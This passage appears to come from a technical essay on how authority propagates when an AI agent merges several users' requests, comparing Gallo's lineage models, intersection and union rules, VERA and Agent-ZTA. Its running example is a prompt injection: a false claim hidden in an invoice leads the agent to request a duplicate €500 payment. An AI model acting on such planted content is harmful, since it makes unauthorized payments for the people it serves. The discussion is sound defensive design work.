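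The company can avoid the shared register by naming one boundary in advance as the only one that may accept the next step. That boundary can decide alone, but the work stops if it fails. A budget can be divided in advance, unlike the right to make one particular payment once. If Dublin and Frankfurt each get €500 before the link fails, each can approve payments up to that amount without consulting the other.

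### Merging Alice's and Bob's requests

Suppose Alice's summary repeats a false claim, hidden in the invoice, that the payment to the supplier failed. While writing the report, the agent reads the claim and asks to pay the supplier another €500. Both requests contributed to this call, Alice's by bringing in the claim and Bob's by supplying the payment instructions.

Gallo's September model cannot represent such an action. It assigns each effect *e* a single lineage, and causal attribution requires this to be the lineage of every request that caused the effect. With ℓ_A for the lineage of Alice's request and ℓ_B for that of Bob's, the payment would need

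Lineage(*e*) = ℓ_A and Lineage(*e*) = ℓ_B, although ℓ_A ≠ ℓ_B.

No assignment satisfies both equations, so a premise of the theorem fails and its guarantee no longer covers the payment. A real system that can record only one lineage has to leave out one of the causes. The payments service accepts the call if the system keeps Bob's lineage, which carries permission to pay, and refuses it if the system keeps Alice's.

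In the graph of Gallo's October model, the payment can have several parents. Somebody must then decide how much authority a step with several parents has. Suppose the step that writes the report has these three:

- Alice's summary, with the right to read invoice 17.
- The supplier's branch, with the rights to read the invoice and pay the supplier.
- The lender's branch, with the rights to read the invoice and pay the lender.

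| Rule | What the agent may do in this step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection of the authority contexts | Read the invoice | Proposed for ordinary merges |
| Union of the authority contexts | Read the invoice and make either payment | A possibility, with a related proposal for withdrawing authority |
| Fresh approval | Whatever the approver allows | Proposed in outline, with the details open |

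In September Gallo mentioned intersection only as one possible design, but in October Gallo derived it from the rule that an ordinary step never has more authority than its predecessor. If this rule holds for every parent *p* of a merged step *e*, then the merged step's authority *C*(*e*) ⊆ *C*(*p*) for every *p*, so it can have only the authority that all its parents share. The agent can therefore finish the report but cannot pay. Similarly, in Abadi and Fournet's history-based access control, a program's rights normally shrink to those shared by all the code that has run, unless a special operation restores some of them.

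Intersection also blocks legitimate work. Even without Alice, the two payment branches share only the right to read, so the agent cannot make either payment after merging them, although both branches came from Bob and his request allowed both payments. Gallo intends this, so that a right one branch gave up cannot return because another branch kept it. But if the supplier's payment really had failed, the agent could not repeat it from the merged step without new authority. Shared memory would make the problem worse, as it does for information-flow labels, because the contexts of fifty requests may have almost nothing in common.

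Intersection limits an action's authority but not what influences it. If Alice's request had also allowed payment to the supplier, all the relevant parents could have that right, and the false claim in her summary could still trigger a second payment. Gallo accepts this and leaves such cases to information-flow rules.

Union avoids blocking legitimate work, but it would let the false claim in Alice's summary trigger a payment outside her request's authority, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. Union is more reasonable in a case like Karp's, where a single call needs access that two people granted separately.

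The closest published rule to union covers withdrawn delegations. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) lets a shared agent keep a permission as long as one valid chain of delegations still supports it. If Bob and a colleague have both authorized the agent to pay suppliers and Bob withdraws, the agent can continue for the colleague. In tests on LangGraph, 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input had an agent with more than one parent. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where another parent still supported it, while VERA kept it working in all of them. Liu and colleagues note that policies requiring approval from every parent, or from a minimum number of them, need different rules.

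A system could also refuse to combine authority. In *Agent-ZTA* (2026), each request specifies the one delegation path it relies on, and the system's policy determines which paths may support it. This prevents the agent from silently combining permissions. But if the policy allows the agent to use Bob's path, Alice's summary can still influence a request that specifies that path.

Gallo requires a separate, explicitly authorized event for any authority wider than the intersection. Later steps may have at most the authority that event grants. He leaves open who may authorize it and how to combine the parents' contexts. In the example, Bob is the obvious person to ask, but he could rely on the same report of a failed first payment as the agent did, and approve the second. The approval request should therefore include the payments service's own record, looked up with the original idempotency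 key, which would show that the supplier already has the €500.
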